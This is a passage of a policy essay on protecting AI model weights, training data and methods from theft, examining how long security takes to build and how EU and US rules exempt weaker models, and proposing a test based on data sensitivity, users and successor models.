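Patient thieves could instead attack a frontier laboratory now. On the table's scale, that is worth 100 multiplied by the chance of success, so a state with more than a 2 per cent chance of stealing from an American laboratory would do better there than in the starting case. This ignores the resources needed for the attempt, which are greater at the laboratory. But an intelligence service already in a phone company's network for other reasons needs almost no extra resources to watch the model team, so even an expected value of 0.4 may be enough.

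### Why security takes years

A developer that waits until its model is good before protecting it would first have to search or rebuild its systems, because new security measures don't remove an intruder who already has access. The strongest protections also take a long time to put in place.

RAND's 2024 report on model weights said that if AI improved rapidly over the next few years, sufficient security would require investments "starting today". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, estimates that the research and development needed for SL5 could take up to five years. On that estimate, a Korean programme that began in March 2027 could take until March 2032 to reach SL5.

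Five years may be too pessimistic for a latecomer, which could buy or copy what others had developed, although governments might keep the best of it secret. A trailing programme may also never attract the kind of attack that SL5 is meant to stop. But Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, warns that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources, so protection that is adequate in 2026 may be inadequate by the time a programme catches up.

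Securing models is slow work, even for the leading companies. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, a security level that should stop criminal groups and insiders but not the hackers of a capable state. The report relied on two unnamed people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

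Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, as saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic had conceded in an August risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. It added that it did not believe any leading developer had reached the level required.

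Two of the best-funded AI companies in the world have not reached SL4 after years of work, so a national programme with a fraction of their staff is unlikely to reach it in the months before a big release.

Stronger security also slows research. World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高* reports Rosen's view that isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers and restricting what employees can access hold back improvements to a model and carry a real economic cost. This trade-off is hard for a programme that is already behind, since every month of delay lowers its chance of catching up.

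A new data centre is the cheapest place to start. Korea hasn't yet installed its 10,000 chips, so it can still decide how they connect to the outside world, who may enter the building and who supplies the parts. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly advise organisations that may one day need the highest security levels to plan now for whatever takes longest, such as buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, even if they finish the work years later.

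### Methods, code and data

An intruder who stays in the network would find algorithmic insights as well as weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use this term for the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight might be a new model design, a better way of cleaning training data, a reinforcement learning recipe or a trick for running a model on fewer chips. It may exist as code, in a design document or only in a few researchers' heads.

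A stolen training method can stay useful for longer than stolen weights, because the thief can apply it to every model they build afterwards. The RAND researchers give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots follow instructions well. Someone who stole it before its inventors published it would have gained no model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on.

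Methods can also be worth more to a thief with more chips than to the developer that invented them. Suppose a Korean team with 10,000 chips finds a way to train equally good models with 10 per cent less computing power. That saves the team the work of 1,000 chips. A rival with 100,000 chips that stole the method would save the work of 10,000, as many as the Korean team has in total. A thief with no chips would gain nothing directly, though it might be able to sell the method.

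How long an insight stays valuable can be estimated roughly. According to the RAND researchers, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If a secret method cuts that computing power by a share s, the head start it gives is:

months of head start = 8 × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

A method that saves 10 per cent is worth a little over one month of the field's ordinary progress, and one that saves 30 per cent is worth about four months. These figures are averages from a period that ended three years ago, and the researchers note that some insights stay valuable for years and others for only weeks.

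Small national teams have an incentive to find such methods because they have few chips. But a thief would probably find few secrets at the more open ones, such as Motif and the Swiss developers of Apertus. A frontier programme with shareholders would probably withhold more.

The training data might be the most valuable thing to steal. The Korean ministry has budgeted 800 billion won, or about $590 million, for roughly a trillion tokens of high-quality text, according to 서. At about four bytes per token, that is four terabytes, twice the size of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits. Copying it under a transfer limit of one megabyte per second would take 46 days. A rival could train several generations of models on it, including models far better than anything Korea had built. A thief could take it in 2027, long before anyone knew whether the programme would catch up.

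Insights, such as a model's architecture, are harder to guard than weights. The RAND researchers consulted 20 experts for their report, who worried most about people, including employees who reveal too much in conversation or at conferences. The experts also rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, such as exploiting exposed passwords or badly configured systems, tampering with outside software a developer uses, and going through former employees.

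The researchers' main proposed defence is to divide the work so that few people know all of it. That would be awkward for the company Korea is considering, which might bring together engineers from several competing firms. The contest has already eliminated three teams. Some of their engineers may join the new programme, and others may take what they learned to a competitor.

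## Do the rules on protecting weights fit weaker models?

Regulators in Brussels and Washington have both written rules on the assumption that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than a free one. This assumption works well for most national models, which trail the free ones, but badly when a model's weights are valuable because of their training data, the people who rely on the model, or what its developer will build next.

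### The European exemption

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to protect them against theft. A voluntary code, drafted by independent experts and published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply. Its security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), contains ten commitments. In the sixth, which covers theft, signatories promise adequate cybersecurity for a model and its physical infrastructure throughout the model's life. But a model is exempt if its "capabilities are inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

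Developers of models that aren't exempt have to plan for insiders and for outside groups of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. That is close to RAND's SL3. The listed measures include a register of every device that holds the weights, alerts when somebody copies them to an unmanaged device, encryption, background checks and regular test attacks. These duties end when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

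The exemption covers only the sixth commitment. Under the ninth, a developer has five days to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model, including the copying of weights. The Code therefore seems to require a developer with an exempt model to report a theft but not to prevent one. Without the monitoring that the sixth commitment requires, the developer may never discover the theft.

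The security chapter of the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha are among the Code's signatories. The exemption for weaker models is in the Code, not the Act, and according to the Code's introduction, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A signatory that left a weak model unprotected would therefore have a good defence, but not immunity. This began to matter in August 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

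### What counts as inferior

The Code doesn't define "inferior", and whether Mistral's Large 4 qualifies depends on the definition. The table applies three possible meanings to the two versions that existed in October 2026, before Mistral published the weights.

| Meaning of "inferior" | Preview, 6 October | Final version, shortly before release |
|---|---|---|
| Lower overall score than a free model | Exempt | Exempt |
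| Lower than one free model on every test | Probably exempt | Not exempt, because it led GLM-5.3 by a point on programming |
| Lower on dangerous abilities such as cyberattacks | Probably exempt | Unclear, because it tied with a free model on a cyber test |

A model can also trail one free model at programming and another at biology without trailing either at both. Such a model may not qualify for the exemption, which refers to "at least one model".

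The drafters did write a careful comparison for deciding when a developer can skip some safety work because its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The model must score no higher than the reference model on every relevant test, with a margin for uncertainty, and the developer must know of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the skipped work. The security exemption has no list of tests and no margin for uncertainty.

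The exemption is easy to misstate. A template for company safety policies from METR (2025), an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, applies the security duties to models "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model". Read literally, this would cover nearly every model, since nearly all are at least as good as some old, weak open-weight model.

The AI Office has been warier of a similar argument in some companies' safety policies, where marginal-risk clauses let a company accept a danger because a competitor's model already poses it. After meeting signatories in July 2026, the AI Office said that such clauses should apply only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence, according to Digital-Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026). The article doesn't connect this with the security exemption, which rests on the same reasoning.

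### The American rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an American export control, 4E091, on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications). Officials left out smaller models because copies already existed around the world and foreign developers offered equivalents. They also left out closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, since a hostile buyer would have "no incentive to divert" their weights.

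Officials didn't plan to compare such models test by test. They would estimate how many operations a developer would need to match the best published model on a set of common benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. The control then applied only above this threshold:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and the operations needed to match the best published model

This was more predictable than the European wording, but it measured the effort put into training a model rather than the model's ability, so an unusually well-trained small model could outperform every freely available one and still fall outside the controls.

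The rule also covered models derived from published ones. A developer could download an open model and train it further without coming under the control, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the number needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. (The rule's introduction gives the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵.) The rule's worked example for a simple network gives a way to estimate the number:

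operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose a ministry fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 20,000 documents of 1,000 words each, about 27 million tokens, and goes through them five times. That takes 6 × 70 billion × 135 million, or about 5.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is less than 1/400,000 of the limit. The total would be the same however sensitive the documents were.

The rules were stricter for distilled models. If more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, the operations used to train it counted too. Under this wording, a small model distilled from a very large closed one could be controlled even if a freely available model was better, because the exclusion for weaker models was also based on operations.

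The rule also applied to models that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology. Companies from France, South Korea, Japan and 15 other countries could use an exception if they took specified security measures. Switzerland, India, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates weren't among those 18 countries. Kurosaki notes that the US government rescinded the rule in May 2025, the month companies were due to start complying.

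### Which models the laws cover

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must protect it against theft. The Act's underlying test is whether a model matches the most advanced ones, but those keep improving while the threshold stays the same, so some trailing models exceed it. Their developers can try to convince the Commission that the presumption is wrong.

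Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold. Motif 3 uses 13 billion parameters per token, so it would have needed about 128 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold. For other programmes, the number of chips gives a rough guide. The next table assumes that each current chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a Rubin chip performs 3.5 times as many, and all the chips work on one model.

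| Cluster | Time to reach 10²⁵ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| Korean contest team, 1,000 chips | 116 days | Over 3 years |
| Mistral, 3,800 chips | 30 days | 10 months |
| Korea's planned frontier programme, 10,000 Rubin chips | 3 days | 33 days |

Large 4 is therefore probably above the European threshold and below the American ones.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's law. Neither law exempts a model because a better one is free, but hardly any national developer meets both the compute and revenue thresholds. A new Korean company, for example,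 could train a model above 10²⁶ operations in its first year and have almost no revenue.

The AI Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion refers to systems, not general-purpose models, so Mistral can't avoid its duties for a commercial model by also selling it to the army. A version that only the army uses probably falls outside the Act altogether.

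### The four cases under the European wording

The Code's glossary specifies that comparisons under the sixth commitment concern a single version of a model. A developer therefore needs to make a separate comparison for each model file it stores.

| File | Security duties under the sixth commitment? |
|---|---|
| Larger unreleased version, clearly weaker than the best free model | No |
| Larger unreleased version, about level with it | Unclear |
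| Fine-tune for the armed forces alone | No, because it is probably outside the Act |
| Fine-tune for a civilian ministry | Probably not |
| Version without safeguards of a trailing model | No |
| Version without safeguards of the best open model | Probably yes |
| Successor stronger than every free model | Yes |

The rules fit the civilian fine-tune worst. Under Commission guidelines, somebody who modifies a general-purpose model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which a ministry's fine-tune never would. Even if the ministry or its supplier did count as the developer, the exemption compares only capabilities, so a model trained on witness statements would be treated the same as one trained on public laws, although a thief might recover names from the first.

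A version without safeguards usually has the same abilities as the public version of the model. It therefore isn't inferior to the public version and can't be exempt on that basis, but it can be exempt if another company's free model is stronger. Developers would have to test the version without safeguards directly to find out, because refusals lower the public version's scores. If a developer trains a version to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it might lead the free models on biology but trail them overall. Whether it is exempt then depends on what "inferior" means.

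The Code also asks developers to give outside evaluators access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to consider security when they do. But if a model is exempt from the sixth commitment, its developer has no register of copies to rely on.

The duties take effect late for a strong successor to a weaker model. Under the sixth commitment, developers are meant to take a model's "current and expected capabilities" into account, which would suit a programme that hopes to catch up. But a developer is exempt from that commitment if all its present checkpoints trail the free models. It could become subject to the full duties in the last weeks of a training run. Strong protection takes years to build, and an intruder may already be inside by then.

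### Duties outside AI law

Some of the gaps matter less because other laws fill them. In many countries, a document that draws on secret material has the same classification as that material until an official decides otherwise. Governments have said little in public about whether weights count as such a document. A cautious ministry would protect them as strictly as the most secret file in the training set, which would be far stricter than anything in the Code.

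Data protection law applies regardless of a model's ranking. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board advised that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting people's data out of it is insignificant. If a civilian ministry's model fails this test, the ministry has to protect the weights as personal data and generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator of a theft. Armed forces and intelligence agencies mostly fall outside this regulation, so they rely on classification rules to protect their models.

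International law offers less help after a theft by a foreign state. According to Kurosaki, France and the African Union regard any unauthorised access to a country's networks as a violation of its sovereignty. Most Western states require some damage or loss of function as well, and copying weights causes neither. He suggests that a state's export controls on weights are evidence that losing them is not trivial. By the same reasoning, a government that exempts weaker models from protection will find it harder to complain when someone steals one.

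### What national programmes have published

No national programme appears to have published a security standard specifically for its weights. The closest public statements concern buildings and data, such as the isolation of France's Asgard supercomputer and Ukraine's promise to keep sensitive data in the country. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists two companies with national roles, Naver and the Emirati company G42, among twelve that have published policies on severe risks. These policies are voluntary, and Naver has left the Korean contest. Governments may have written confidential security terms into their contracts.

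### A test that looks beyond capability

A more proportionate rule would keep the comparison with free models and add three other questions. Did the developer train the file on sensitive data? Do officials or companies rely on this exact version? Will the same network later hold a much better model? The strictest answer would decide:

protection = the highest level that any of the four answers calls for

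No regulator has adopted such a test. The levels below are suggestions on RAND's scale.

| File or network | Deciding question | Suggested level |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | None | No protection against copying |
| Unreleased checkpoint, weaker than free models, trained on public text | Capability | SL1 |
| Private version that a tax office uses to read letters | Users | SL3, because the likely attackers are fraudsters |
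| Fine-tune on a ministry's confidential files | Data | At least the level of the files |
| Version trained to be as dangerous as possible | Capability in the dangerous subject | SL3 or higher |
| New cluster for Korea's frontier programme | Successor | SL3 from the start, in a building planned for SL5 |

The question about successors applies to the network, because an intruder who stays there can steal a later model, whatever the current one can do. The other three questions apply to the weights file, and the developer should ask them again whenever it retrains the model or finds a new customer.

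Some protection is cheap. A register of copies costs almost nothing and would help with the problem at Fireworks, where a supplier held the stolen files. Limits on outgoing traffic can work even for small models if the owner sets them low enough. At 25 kilobytes per second, a 64-gigabyte model would take about a month to copy, but the owner could still send about 6,000 tokens of ordinary text per second, enough for more than 100 officials to receive answers at once.

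Other measures, such as background checks, outside security reviews and hardware that keeps weights encrypted during use, are expensive for a programme with a few dozen engineers and slow its research. Some would be especially awkward for universities, where visiting researchers and doctoral students often need direct access to the weights so they can read or change them in experiments on how a model works. Applying SL3 to every unreleased file would harm this research and protect very little.

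Another advantage of capability is that outsiders can check it. Officials judging whether a model might contain something sensitive have a strong incentive to say yes, and could end up requiring protection for harmless models. Developers tell their funders that they will reach the frontier, so the successor question could cover programmes with no real chance of doing so.

These objections are strongest against the successor question and weakest against the data question, because a ministry has already decided how sensitive its files are and can apply that decision to the weights with little new judgement. The users question is nearly as easy to answer, since the developer knows which offices run its private versions. I would ask the successor question only of programmes with the money and chips to train a model near the frontier. That would include Korea's new company but not a university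 consortium that publishes its checkpoints.
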